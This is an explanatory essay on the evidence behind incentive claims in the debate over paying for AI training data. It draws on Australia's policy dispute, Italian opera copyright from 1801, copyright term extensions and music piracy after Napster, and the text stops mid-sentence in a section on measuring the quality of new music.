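# Claims about incentives in the debate over AI training data, and the evidence for them

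## What arguments about training data assume about incentives

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video on request. The companies that develop it train their models on very large collections of existing work. Training involves copying that work, at least temporarily, and copyright law requires the owner's permission to copy it unless an exception applies. Developers have often trained on copyrighted work without asking or paying. Courts and governments in several countries are now deciding whether this is allowed.

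Both sides of the debate over AI training data support their positions with predictions about behaviour. Publishers predict fewer new books if developers don't pay for training data. Developers and their allies predict that strict rules will send AI investment abroad. Each prediction is an incentive claim, meaning a factual claim about how people or firms will behave if a rule on training data changes. The truth of such a claim doesn't depend on who makes it, and it can be checked, at least in principle.

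### The dispute in Australia

A developer who trains a model in Australia needs permission from every copyright owner whose work it copies. Scott Farquhar, a former chief executive of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, wants to change that rule. He told the National Press Club that doing so "could unlock billions of dollars of foreign investment", Capital Brief reported. The Australian Publishers Association warned a government inquiry that if copyright weakens, publishers will "inevitably scale back investment in new local content", with fewer titles and lost jobs.

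*Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report of an inquiry by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic research body, found no modelling of how a change in copyright law would affect investment in AI training in Australia. It cited a British estimate that a commercial exception for text and data mining (a rule that allows copying for computer analysis without the owner's permission) would raise investment in related activities by £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion, which the Commission called very modest for an economy of Britain's size. The Commission thought it was too early to know how large the problem with creators' incentives was. It advised the government to monitor licensing markets, creators' royalties and foreign court rulings for three years before considering a review.

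The Australian government ruled out a broad copyright exception in October 2025, as the law firm Mallesons noted in *Creators first?* (2025). By July 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026), AI companies including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars in data centres in return for a copyright carve-out. *No free pass for AI*, by the law firm Hamilton Locke, describes Anthropic's position differently. It reports that the company had not sought an exemption but wanted certainty about copyright before investing, and that the company said it could not efficiently find and license the many small owners. In September, leaked proposals showed ministers considering ways to allow training on local work, according to *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026).

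Rightsholders protested in a joint letter to the prime minister, published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), which warned against weaker protection "in exchange for speculative AI investments". The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) predicted that the schemes under discussion would bring "creative contraction" and "AI stagnation" because voluntary licensing would stop. By November 2026, both camps were predicting that Australia would get more investment if they won and less if the other camp did.

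### Why copyright exists and what it costs

The economic case for copyright starts from the fact that a novel or a film costs a lot to make and very little to copy. Lutes (2025) explains the argument in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume by economists whom the US Copyright Office convened. A copier doesn't bear the cost of writing a novel, so they can sell it for less than the author does. Competition among copiers then pushes the price towards the cost of making one more copy, which for a digital file is about zero. The author can't earn back the cost of writing the novel, and may not write it if they expect this. Copyright keeps copiers out, so the owner can charge more than a copy costs to make and recover the cost of the work.

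The higher price is also the system's main drawback. Suppose a novel costs $45,000 to write and publish, and 10,000 people want to read it. Half would pay up to $10 and half up to $4. Without copyright, copies are free and nobody recovers the $45,000. With copyright, the publisher charges $10, sells 5,000 copies and takes in $50,000, so the book exists. But the other 5,000 readers go without, although supplying them would have cost nothing, and society loses the $20,000 the book was worth to them. Later writers also pay more to build on the book.

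How strong copyright should be therefore depends on costs, which change with technology. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024), in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, expect generative AI to reduce the need for protection in some ways and increase it in others. If writing tools cut the cost of that novel to $35,000, a price of $4 would cover it and weaker protection would be enough. If a chatbot's paraphrase draws away half the buyers, even the $10 price brings in only $25,000, and the author needs more protection than before.

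These arguments depend on the supply response, which is how much the output of new work changes when creators' expected income changes. Economists often express it as an elasticity. If creators expect 10% less income and make 2% fewer works, the elasticity is 0.2. If the elasticity is near zero, a payment rule mostly moves money between people and has little effect on what gets made.

The number probably differs from case to case. People also create for pleasure and recognition, and Michael Smith and Rahul Telang, writing in Lutes's volume, point out that training without credit or consent could weaken those motives even where no money is lost. Somebody may write a screenplay for nothing, but investors finance a film expecting a return.

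### Six claims

Six incentive claims recur in the debate, and people often make several of them at once.

- Unpaid training reduces creation. The Australian Publishers Association and the Digital Creators Coalition both make this claim. The crux is whether training replaces something the owner would otherwise have sold. If readers ask a chatbot for the day's news and cancel a subscription, it does. If training is simply an extra use, the owner's commercial reward is no lower than it was before AI. Smith and Telang expect a mixture.

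- AI output cuts creators' income, and they make less as a result. Musicians' and authors' groups fear this kind of displacement, in which buyers take AI output instead of human work. It takes two steps, a loss of income and then a fall in output, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A licence fee for training would not by itself prevent it, since a model trained on licensed songs competes with songwriters just as well. American litigants have a legal version, market dilution, on which a flood of AI output harms the market for the works used in training even when it copies none of them.

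- Licensing markets will form if the law requires permission. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, cites a century of licensing radio, television and streaming. Developers answer with transaction costs: the cost of finding owners, bargaining, checking rights and paying out. The Productivity Commission thinks both are right about different material. Books, music, film and journalism have identifiable owners, and deals for them exist. For small websites and most users' posts it found direct licensing commercially infeasible, because the owners are so many and so hard to trace.

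- Payments reach creators and lead to new work. The clearest statement is in the Copyright Agency's *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025). The agency, a not-for-profit that licenses work for 40,000 members, describes a "permanent loop" in which developers' fees pay for new content that developers then need. The weak point is that the party selling the licence may not be the person who made the work. Reddit licenses its users' posts to AI developers because its terms of service let it do so.

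- AI needs copyrighted work, and a steady flow of it. Both sides assert this, the Copyright Agency as a reason to pay and developers as a reason for access. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, say that leading developers have already mined much of the high-quality material online, while owners move new material behind paywalls or into exclusive deals. Developers also assert that any single work is worth almost nothing to a model. Both can be true, but in that case need for the mass of work would not give any one author much to bargain with.

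- AI investment follows permissive law. Farquhar makes this claim, and an article in The Strategist, *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, names the United States, Canada and Japan as places developers could go instead. The Copyright Agency replies that Singapore has an exception and yet a data centre is going up just over the border in Malaysia, which has none. One data centre settles very little. The Productivity Commission lists electricity prices and skilled labour among the other things that matter, and regards a change in copyright as potentially necessary for attracting training, but not sufficient.

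### Stock and flow

The incentive argument concerns the flow of new works that people make each year. It does not apply to the stock of existing works, because a fee paid in 2026 cannot have caused anyone to write a novel published in 1995. De Rassenfosse and colleagues say that preserving revenue from existing works "is not the goal". Australian copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so some of the fees for training on existing works would go to the heirs of authors who have died and can no longer respond to incentives.

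Payment for old work can still affect new work by changing what authors expect. An author who sees developers pay for a 1995 novel may expect to earn something from a 2027 one. The economists in Lutes's volume discuss a close parallel, an AI imitation of the dead comedian George Carlin. They note that it could not alter Carlin's own incentives, but living performers might learn from it how others would one day treat their voices. Licence income also gives a publisher more money for new titles, though the publisher may spend it on something else. Either effect could be small, and payment guarantees neither.

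This also weakens the developers' case. Free use of existing works leaves the supply of new works intact only if creators believe that the permission won't extend to future works. A standing exception also covers next year's novels, and novelists can anticipate that when deciding whether to write them.

The incentive to create work also differs from the incentive to publish it openly. Smith and Telang warn that owners who now publish openly and live on advertising will have reason to put up paywalls, so that developers must negotiate. Readers would then lose access even if writers wrote as much as before. When studies of online platforms find a fall in public uploads, it therefore may not mean that people are creating less. Either change would leave less material for a developer that relies on the open web, but the difference matters for the argument that copyright sustains creation.

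### The four legal regimes

Most proposals are versions of four rules, which differ in who has to act and who sets the price.

| Regime | Can a developer train without asking? | Who sets the payment? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Yes | Nobody, since there is none | Singapore; Japan, more narrowly |
| Exception with opt-out | Yes, unless the owner has reserved the work | Owner and developer, for reserved works | European Union |
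| Permission required | No | Owner and developer, or a body acting for owners | Australia |
| Statutory licence | Yes | A public authority, if the parties can't agree | Copying by Australian schools and government |

The United States does not fit neatly into any of the rows. Its fair use rule permits some copying without permission, and judges apply it case by case using four factors, including the effect on the work's market. If a court finds training fair, the result resembles an exception; otherwise, the developer needs permission. Cooper and colleagues explain that the European rule comes from Article 4 of a 2019 copyright directive, and that owners can opt their works out through website metadata or terms of service.

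With an opt-out, also called rights reservation, the owner has to act. That matters most to individuals and small firms with little time or technical skill. The Copyright Agency says that opt-outs do not work in practice. It quotes OpenAI's complaint to the British government that Europe lacks clear technical standards, which leaves everybody unsure which reservations count. OpenAI wants an exception with no opt-out.

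A collective licence is one licence covering many owners' works, sold by a body that acts for them. It cuts transaction costs, and under the permission rule an owner can stay out of it. Under a statutory licence, owners are paid but cannot refuse. In Australia the Copyright Tribunal can set the fees. Extended collective licensing, one of the options before the Australian government, is an intermediate option in which the licence also covers owners who never joined the body, unless they opt out. Supporters of a statutory licence have to show that the money reaches creators and that the authority can set a sensible rate, but they don't have to show that licensing markets will form.

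### What would count as evidence

To test an incentive claim, a researcher has to compare what people did under a rule with what they would have done without it. Nobody can directly observe the second part, called the counterfactual, and types of evidence differ mostly in how well they approximate it.

Surveys are poor evidence of how people respond to incentives. In August 2025 The Music reported an APRA AMCOS finding that 82% of Australian music creators were concerned that AI could stop them making a living. This is good evidence that musicians are worried, but it doesn't show whether they have written fewer songs, or would. Asking musicians whether they intend to stop would come closer, but they don't have to act on their answers, and people who know that a policy is under debate have some reason to overstate their intentions. Surveys of AI executives about where they plan to build have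 the same problem.

A forecast such as the £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion for Britain is calculated from assumptions about how firms respond. A government can use it to judge whether a plausible effect is large or small, but it isn't evidence that firms do respond that way. For any forecast, it is therefore useful to check where the assumed response came from.

Licensing deals are better evidence than stated intentions because they are real behaviour, but they support only narrow conclusions. The Productivity Commission observes that developers tend to seek a deal when the material is behind a paywall or when they want to reproduce text word for word. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp shows that two large companies can agree on a licence. It is weak evidence that a permission rule alone would create a market for blog posts, and it doesn't show whether News Corp commissioned more journalism.

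A natural experiment is an event that affects some people and not similar others, so that comparing them shows its effect. Suppose a photo site releases some members' pictures for AI training, and over the next year those members upload 20% fewer pictures while other members upload 5% fewer. The estimated effect is a fall of 15 percentage points, assuming that uploads by the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The photography site Unsplash created a similar situation when it released contributors' pictures for AI training. Even a reliable result has limits, since amateur photographers may react quite differently from a film studio, and a year may be too short for people to change careers. Still, a natural experiment shows what people did when a rule changed, which surveys and forecasts cannot, so it deserves the most weight.

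### Lemley's charge and Merges's reply

People have long complained that there is too little evidence for intellectual property (IP) rights, which include copyright and patents. In *Faith-Based Intellectual Property* (2015), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argues that IP rights are a form of regulation, because they restrict what some people may do with their own property so that others will create more. Like any regulation, he says, they should be backed by evidence that their benefits exceed their costs. In 1958 the economist Fritz Machlup told the US Congress that the evidence would justify neither creating a patent system if none existed nor abolishing the existing one. Lemley accepts that relying on theory was reasonable then, but researchers have studied IP extensively since the 1980s, and he reads their results as mixed. Patents may be justified in biomedicine but not elsewhere.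 The profits of copyright industries have no obvious relation to how much piracy they suffer. Money does not seem to be the main motive of most creators, although it allows some to create professionally. Legislators kept expanding IP rights while this research accumulated.

Lemley mainly criticizes scholars who responded to this evidence by giving up the incentive argument but keeping its conclusion. His chief example is Robert Merges of Berkeley, who had written that he "cannot justify our current IP system on the basis of verifiable data" and that his faith in it had only grown. Lemley objects that no finding could ever count against such a belief. He adds that the principle that people are entitled to own what they make is hard to apply in practice, because it gives no answer when a second person has made something new out of the first person's work. He also accuses people who hold that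 "information wants to be free" of ignoring evidence. He does not propose abolishing IP.

Merges (2017) answered in *Against Utilitarian Fundamentalism* that "there are many paths to the truth". According to a sympathetic summary, C-IP2's *In Defense of an Inclusive IP Conversation* (2017), Merges said that he had never rejected data as such but doubted whether the available data were adequate. He argued that nobody could add up all the consequences of even one rule on internet providers' liability. He also cited experiments in which children link ownership to creative labour, as a sign that people broadly share judgments about what makers are owed. He objected to counting only results, because enslaving writers might deliver books efficiently and everyone would still reject it. In an earlier essay, Merges (2015) had called IP a fundamental but not absolute right, which the state may limit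 in time, regulate and tax.

Merges's reply seems strong on the narrow point that a person can support a rule on grounds of fairness without making any prediction. It does less to settle how much protection fairness requires, or what to do about Lemley's second maker. A 2025 article, *IP's Pluralism Puzzle*, finds that surprisingly few scholars have spelled out an argument for IP that combines several values, and that such arguments face serious objections.

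Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in July 2026 that no company should train on Australian work "without the artist's control" (quoted in AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). His position doesn't depend on a forecast of how many songs Australians will write, so a study showing that songwriters write as much as ever would not count against it. Someone who demands payment because there will otherwise be fewer songs is making a forecast, and needs another reason if it turns out to be wrong. Fairness may be one, and it also applies to people the incentive argument leaves out, such as the family of a novelist who died in 1990.

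## Italian opera and the effect of introducing or extending copyright

Most countries have had copyright for so long that nobody can observe what their creators would do without it. Italy in the early nineteenth century is a rare exception. Two Italian states acquired copyright in 1801 and their neighbours did not, because of the order of Napoleon's victories. *Copyright and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) uses this natural experiment to test whether composers write more operas when they have copyright. Its result is probably the best evidence for the incentive argument, and a study for the European Parliament draws on it in discussing payment for AI training.

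### How Lombardy and Venetia got copyright

After Napoleon invaded Italy in 1796, Lombardy and Venetia became part of the Cisalpine Republic, a new state under French control. In May 1801 the republic adopted France's copyright law of 1793, which gave composers exclusive rights to their work for life and gave their heirs those rights for ten more years. France's 1804 civil code left copyright in place where it existed but didn't introduce it anywhere else, so states that came under French rule later, such as Tuscany in 1809, got the code without copyright. Lombardy and Venetia remained the only Italian states with copyright until 1826.

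Before the 1801 law, an impresario (the manager who put on a theatre's operas) paid the composer once, for the new score. If the opera succeeded, other theatres could stage it without paying the composer, and they often got the score by bribing a copyist. Under the law, composers could charge for every repeat performance. Giuseppe Mosca's 1802 contract with La Scala in Milan gave him 3,500 francs for the score and 250 francs for each repeat that season, so fourteen repeats would double his pay. In 1803 Stefano Pavesi thought 3,000 francs was too little from the royal theatre in Turin, where composers had no copyright. He wrote that he could earn more in Venice, where he got 200 francs for each repeat.

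### What happened to the number and quality of operas

Giorcelli and Moser collected 2,598 operas by 705 Italian-born composers from reference books covering 1770 to 1900, and recorded where each premiered. Opera suits this kind of count because premieres were public and enthusiasts kept unusually good records. The main comparison covers the twenty years on either side of the law.

| New operas per state per year | 1781–1800 | 1801–1820 |
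|---|---|---|
| Lombardy and Venetia | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Six states without copyright | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Output also rose in the states without copyright, so the law can't explain the whole increase in Lombardy and Venetia. Subtracting the rise elsewhere leaves about 2.2 extra operas per state per year, a 157% increase over the average of 1.4 before 1801. Composers and librettists in the two states also produced more new librettos (the texts of operas), symphonies and songs.

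The study measures quality by popularity and durability, not artistic merit, using three tests: whether a standard reference book of notable performances lists the opera, whether the Metropolitan Opera in New York performed it at least once between 1900 and 2014, and whether Amazon sold a complete recording in 2014. Lombardy and Venetia did better on all three after 1801. The Metropolitan performed 4 of their operas from the twenty years before the law and 25 from the twenty years after it, compared with 8 and 18 for the other six states.

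These are large differences between small numbers, so a handful of gifted composers could produce them. The estimates hold up when the most prolific tenth of composers is excluded. When the most prolific fifth is excluded, the estimates are still positive but too imprecise to rule out no effect, including on the number of operas.

Copyright could plausibly raise quality, because a composer who earns money from each repeat performance has reason to write something that people will want to see again. Gioachino Rossini, annoyed at what theatres paid, threatened to include pieces with "nothing new in them but the variations".

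Fewer towns also seem to have heard each new opera under the law. In the performance records for 1801 to 1820, no opera that premiered in the two states under the new law was staged at a second theatre there. There had been ten such repeat performances in the previous twenty years. Giorcelli and Moser cite the absence of repeats as evidence that the authorities enforced copyright.

### Objections to the comparison

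The estimate of 2.2 operas is right only if, without the copyright law, output in Lombardy and Venetia would have changed as it did in the other states. Before 1801 the two groups of states produced operas at about the same rate, with no sign of diverging. They also had similar populations, incomes and numbers of theatres that staged opera. All the states came under French rule sooner or later, and the estimate barely changes after adjusting for how long each spent under it. The authors also read all 414 laws and edicts that the Cisalpine Republic issued between 1797 and 1805, and found none besides the copyright law that concerned the arts.

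Milan is a harder problem because it became the republic's capital in 1797 and artists and intellectuals moved there from other parts of Italy. When Giorcelli and Moser leave out Milan and Venice, they find 0.9 extra operas a year, a 66% increase, instead of 2.2. Some of that drop would be expected if copyright works, because the right to charge for repeat performances is worth more in a city with big audiences. Cities that already had two or more opera theatres did respond more strongly than cities with one. But the same pattern would appear if artists were following money and patronage to the capital, so the estimate that excludes the two cities is safer.

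Composers might also have moved to where the copyright was, which would add operas in Milan and remove them elsewhere. The study found none who moved to Lombardy or Venetia from other Italian states, but Italians working in France and Austria came home at a rate of 4.75 a year after 1801, compared with 1.25 before. Allowing for these returning composers, the others still wrote about 1.1 more operas a year each, a rise of 92%, so relocation explains some of the result but not most of it. The returning composers accounted for a much larger share of the gain in quality than of the gain in output.

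Because only two states were in the group that gained copyright, something else that happened in both could still distort the comparison. Later events make this less likely. The other six states adopted copyright between 1826 and 1840, mostly for political reasons connected with Italian unification, and states with copyright again produced about 2.6 more operas a year than states without it.

### Why longer copyright did little

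Italian states then lengthened their terms. In Lombardy and Venetia, copyright after the composer's death rose from 10 years to 30 in 1840, and to 40 in 1865. Composers there wrote 5.59 new operas per state per year under the first term, 5.60 under the second and 5.1 under the third. Across all of Italy, extensions coincided with a fall in output. Giorcelli and Moser acknowledge that these comparisons are weaker than the one for 1801, and the fall could have other causes, but it is hard to find any sign of a benefit.

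Few operas lasted long enough to gain from the change. A composer of average age at a premiere could expect to live another 29 years, so a term of life plus ten years gave about 39 years of protection. After 39 years, theatres were still staging 27 of the 173 operas in the reference book of notable performances.

The other reason is that people value distant income very little. Seventeen economists made this point to the US Supreme Court in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, an unsuccessful challenge to the Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998. The Act added 20 years to American copyright for both existing and new works, so that individual authors' rights lasted for life plus 70 years. Milton Friedman and Ronald Coase also signed the economists' brief, *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002). In a reply, *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, Liebowitz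 and Margolis (2004) counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and acknowledged that the group represented a wide spectrum of economic opinion.

The economists' argument rests on present value, meaning what a future payment is worth today. At 7% interest, $1 invested now grows to $1.07 in a year, so $1 due in *n* years is worth 1/1.07ⁿ today. Suppose an author publishes a book, lives another 30 years, and the book earns $1 in royalties every year. Under the old term the royalties last 80 years, and their present value is

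1/1.07 + 1/1.07² + … + 1/1.07⁸⁰ = (1 − 1.07⁻⁸⁰)/0.07 = $14.22.

If an author lives for 30 years after writing a book, the 1998 Act extends its copyright from 80 years to 100. At 7% interest, the extension raises the value of $1 a year in royalties, when the book is written, from $14.22 to $14.27, a gain of 0.33%. The gain is 1.28% at 5% interest and 0.04% at 10%. These figures overstate the gain, because they assume that a book earns as much in its hundredth year as in its first. If each 1% rise in income produced 0.2% more works, a 0.33% rise would produce 0.07% more, or about one extra book for every 1,500.

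By the same formula, some extensions are worth much more, mainly because the extra money arrives sooner. Doubling a 14-year term to 28 years raises the present value of royalties by 39%. The Italian extension of 1840 lies in between. Going from 39 years to 59 adds about 6% for an opera that theatres never stop performing, and perhaps 1% after allowing for how few operas lasted.

For works that already existed in 1998, the economists called the extra royalties "simply a windfall". In response to the argument that owners would spend the windfall on new projects, they said that a company that can borrow already funds every project it expects to be profitable, and extra cash does not make other projects profitable. They made an exception for artists who are short of money and can't borrow, though few of those artists would own a copyright that was about to expire.

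Giuseppe Verdi's career shows that a composer with fewer money worries may not write more. He composed 14 operas in the 1840s. In the 1850s, fees under the copyright law of 1840 let him stop working, as he put it, like a galley slave, and he composed 7. From the 1870s he wrote one per decade. Musicologists disagree about whether the later operas are better.

### Effects on price and availability

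Longer copyright also affects readers, even if it leads to no new work. The UK Copyright Act of 1814 is a useful case because Parliament lengthened copyright almost as a by-product. According to MacGarvie and Moser (2014), in *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, the Act was intended to clarify which libraries should get free copies of new books. It doubled the term for books by dead authors from 14 years to 28, and extended the term for books by living authors from 28 years to the rest of the author's life. Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018), in *Dead poets' property*, compared the two groups and found that doubling the term was associated with prices about 50% higher. Publishers used to sell a book at a high price first and cut the price later for readers willing to wait, and a longer term let them delay the cut.

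Evidence on the 1998 Act is more contested. The Act kept American books published from 1923 onwards in copyright for another 20 years, while earlier books were already out of copyright. Reimers (2019), in *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, compared bestselling novels published before and after that cutoff. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Lengthy copyrights and orphaned books* (2019), novels still in copyright had 26 fewer editions in 2013, and those out of copyright were about 27% cheaper. Reimers concluded that readers lost more from the extension than copyright owners gained. Readers lost consumer surplus, which is the difference between what they would be willing to pay for books and what they do pay. Much of the loss came from orphan works, which publishers cannot license for new editions because nobody can trace the owners. An earlier comparison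 of bestsellers by Heald also found that more of the books out of copyright were still in print.

Liebowitz (2023), in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?*, disputes this reading. Many of the editions that a trade directory lists as "in print" come from companies that print a copy only when somebody orders one. In his sample of old bestsellers, 480 of 774 listed editions sold no copies in 2004. When he counted sales instead, copyrighted titles sold almost four times as many copies as titles out of copyright, although they cost somewhat more. He suggests that exclusive rights give a publisher reason to promote an old book, because without them its advertising would also help sell rivals' editions. *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing: Comment* reruns Reimers's model on corrected data and reverses the result, finding that copyright leaves society better off. It also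 finds no statistically significant price difference among new books.

Part of the price finding was fragile from the start. *The Effects of Intellectual Property on the Market for Existing Creative Works* (Reimers 2013), a draft of the study, found a significant price difference only for e-books. Liebowitz's sales data cover new printed books but leave out free downloads, which is how many people read novels that are out of copyright. Old books in copyright do seem to have fewer editions, but it is much less certain that readers are worse off. Neither side tests whether the Act led anyone to write a new book, and Reimers explicitly assumes that it did not.

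### Old works as material for new ones

People also use existing works to make new ones, and copyright raises the cost of doing so. Akerlof and colleagues gave the example of a documentary maker who needs short clips from many owners, has to find each owner and agree a price, and may have to drop the project if one refuses. The 1998 Act prolonged these transaction costs by 20 years, so the economists expected fewer new works.

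*Does Copyrights Increase Creativity?*, Giorcelli and Moser's short summary of their own work, says that the costs of copyright are "especially damaging" in fields where new work depends on old work. A wartime episode supports this claim. In 1942 the US government's Book Republication Program let American publishers reprint German science books without their owners' permission. The economists Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser studied the consequences, and Techdirt's *Study Shows That Wartime Program To Abolish Copyright On German Science Books* (2018) reported substantial benefits to the United States. Giorcelli and Moser write that cheaper access to existing books let more people take part in research, and that they produced more new science that built on those books.

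AI developers can fairly cite this, since they too want to use existing works as material. But the program suspended the rights of authors in an enemy country, whose books already existed, and the study measured the work of the people who read those books. It does not show whether authors would have kept writing if they had expected every later book to be treated the same way.

### Does a payment for AI training resemble a first right or an extension?

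Introducing copyright and extending it change different parts of a creator's income. In 1801, composers who had earned nothing from repeat performances gained a fee that could double their pay within a season. In 1998, authors who already had 80 years of royalties gained another 20 years at the end of that term. So evidence that introducing copyright leads to more operas is not evidence that extending it would lead to more still, and the failure of extensions to increase output doesn't show that creators would manage without any protection.

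Supporters of payment for AI training can reasonably compare it to the introduction of copyright in 1801. Most developers have used books and songs without paying, as the pirate theatres did with operas. A fee would give creators income from a use that had brought them none, and they would not have to wait 80 years for it. In the economists' example, half the present value comes from the first ten years of royalties. A training fee that added 5% to a new book's earnings every year from publication would raise its present value by 5%, about fifteen times as much as the 1998 extension did.

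Opponents can reply that today's authors, unlike Mosca, already have copyright. A novelist has the exclusive right to sell copies, translations and film rights, and a training fee would add to that income. If the fee added 0.3% a year, its effect on the decision to write would be about as small as that of the 1998 Act. Giorcelli and Moser's favourable conclusion covers only basic protection, lasting no longer than the composer's life. A fee for training on existing books is also largely a windfall in the economists' sense.

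The opponents are right about existing works. For new works, the comparison with 1801 is closer in timing, but the size of the fee matters more than what the change is called, and neither the opera study nor the extension studies can be used to estimate it. Australia already requires permission, so a new exception there would take away part of an existing right, and none of these studies covers how creators respond to that.

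The Italian law of 1801 also let composers stop a rival theatre from staging their operas, whereas a model trained on licensed music can still compete with the musicians who licensed it. Composers earned more each time an opera was performed again, which is the most likely reason that they wrote more operas that lasted. An AI developer that paid a flat rate per song would give songwriters a reason to write more songs, without rewarding them for writing better ones.

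## Recorded music after Napster and Indian film under video piracy

Italian composers gained copyright in 1801, whereas musicians after 1999 kept theirs but lost much of its practical value to file sharing. Napster, a service that let people copy music files from one another's computers, started in 1999. It shut down in 2001, but similar networks replaced it, and by December 2002 the largest had 3.5 million users at a time. If lower income leads to less creative work, the years after Napster are a good place to look for that effect.

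The recording industry expected that. *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (Waldfogel, 2011) quotes the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major labels, as saying that theft had put songwriters out of work and made it harder for new artists to get signed. Economists have studied how much piracy reduced income far more thoroughly than whether the lost income reduced the supply of new music.

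### How much income was lost, and how much of it to piracy

Nobody disputes that revenue collapsed. *How much of the decline in sound recording sales* (Liebowitz 2014) reports that inflation-adjusted American revenue from recorded music had fallen 31% from its 1999 level by 2005 and 70% by 2013. In the rest of the world it had fallen 62% by 2013. These figures exclude fees for public performance and for the use of songs in films.

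Economists dispute the cause. Comparing downloads and sales album by album can't settle the question, because a popular album attracts both buyers and pirates. In *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) avoided this problem by using school holidays in other countries, which changed how fast Americans could download files but had no obvious reason to affect what Americans bought in record shops. If sales of an album dip when holidays abroad make it easier to download, file sharing is the likely reason. They used logs of 1.75 million downloads from the last four months of 2002 and matched the American downloads to weekly sales of 680 albums.

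"The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales" found no effect of downloads on album sales that could be distinguished from zero. Even its least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 3% of sales, which is under a third of the decline in 2002. The paper also notes that households without a computer, which could hardly have been sharing files, cut their spending on CDs by 43% between 1999 and 2004. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because many households bought a computer in those years and those still without one were probably poorer or older than the 1999 group. The main result is also limited, because week-to-week changes over one autumn can show whether a burst of downloads hurts a particular album, but not whether people were losing the habit of buying music.

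Hong's *Measuring the Effect of Napster on Recorded Music Sales* (2013) compared households with and without internet access, before and after Napster appeared. It adjusted for differences between the people online in 2000 and the early adopters of 1997. Hong concluded that file sharing probably explained 20% of the fall in sales, mostly in households with children aged 6 to 17. Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel surveyed American college students and found, in Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's summary, that five downloaded albums displaced one purchase, with no visible effect on the biggest hits.

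In *File-Sharing and Copyright* (2009), Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf read the literature as showing that piracy explained perhaps a fifth of the decline in music sales at most. Liebowitz thinks they mixed up two percentages. Some researchers report lost sales as a share of all sales, others as a share of the decline. American sales in 2002 were 22.5% below the 1999 level, so if file sharing cut sales by 20%, it caused 20/22.5, or 89%, of the decline. Someone who mistakes the 20% for a share of the decline will attribute the remaining 80% to other causes.

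Liebowitz took twelve studies that found file sharing had hurt record sales and calculated the share of the sales decline that it explained in each. In seven of them, and in one of two estimates from an eighth, file sharing explains the whole decline. The average share is slightly over 100%, or 89% if he includes the two published studies that found no harm. The share can exceed 100% if sales would have grown without file sharing. Suppose a shop sells 10 CDs in one year and 8 five years later, but would have sold 12 without file sharing. File sharing reduced its sales by 4, which is 200% of the drop of 2.

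His average needs some caution because two of the twelve studies are his own, two rely on students, and several use internet access as a stand-in for file sharing, which he accepts may overstate the harm. Most of the data also end by 2005, and the two studies with later data attribute about 70% of the fall to piracy. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016) still held in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* that piracy contributed to the fall but was not the main cause. File sharing probably did cause a large part of the loss up to 2005. The exact share matters less for the supply of music, because musicians and labels had lost the income whatever the reason.

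### Why estimates of displacement run from 3.5% to 64%

Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament, reports that studies of music, films and software estimate the sales lost to piracy at between 3.5% and 64%. The range is wide mostly because the amount of piracy differed from place to place.

The 3.5% loss comes from Rob and Waldfogel (2006), *Piracy on the Silver Screen*, a survey of about 500 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each first viewing without payment replaced about one paid viewing, but the overall loss was small because only 5.2% of the students' viewing was unpaid. The 64% is an estimate from Yue (2020), *The effects of movie piracy on box-office revenue*, of the average loss of box-office revenue in China, where piracy is widespread.

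Other film studies fit the same pattern. Herz and Kiljański surveyed almost 30,000 people in Europe and found that an unpaid first viewing displaced 0.37 paid ones, which implied a loss of 4.4% overall, 1.65% in Germany and 10.4% in Spain. A study by Liu, described in Western News (2018), found that file sharing reduced American box office revenue by about 2.7% in 2015.

The share of sales lost depends on the displacement rate, meaning paid viewings lost per unpaid viewing, and on the number of unpaid viewings per paid one. At the European rate of 0.37, a cinema that sells 100 tickets has lost 3.7 of a possible 103.7 sales, or 3.6%, if people also watch its films 10 times without paying. If they watch 480 times without paying, it has lost about 178 of a possible 278, or 64%. The same displacement rate can therefore produce both ends of Peukert's range.

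The displacement rate also changes over time. Liebowitz points out that in the early days of file sharing, most home and car stereos could not play downloaded files. Once people had CD burners and portable players, a free copy became a much better substitute for a CD. So it makes little sense to apply a number from the middle of the range to another market, let alone another technology.

### Measuring the quality of new music

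Waldfogel built three indices of how much good music came out each year. At least 300,000 albums were released between 2000 and 2009, but most albums sell almost nothing, so counting new releases is a poor way to find out whether listeners are getting less good music. Counting only albums that sell more than, say, 5,000 copies doesn't work either, because piracy makes it harder for an album of the same quality to sell that many.

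For one index he used 88 critics' rankings, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums. Critics who rank albums from many years apply one standard to all of them, so the number of albums on a list from each year measures how good that year's music was. He left out the last two years before each list appeared, because critics tend to undervalue recent music, and combined the lists statistically. The critics agree more than one might expect. Radiohead's *Kid A* and Arcade Fire's *Funeral* each appear on 47 of the 56 lists covering the 2000s.

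The other two indices use radio play from 2004 to 2008 and the RIAA's gold and platinum awards, which record when an album passes sales milestones. People play and buy old music less, so Waldfogel compared music of the same age. Suppose five-year-old songs made up 6% of airplay in 2004 and 7% in 2005. Then the songs of 2000 were lasting better than those of 1999. He did this for all ages at once by estimating

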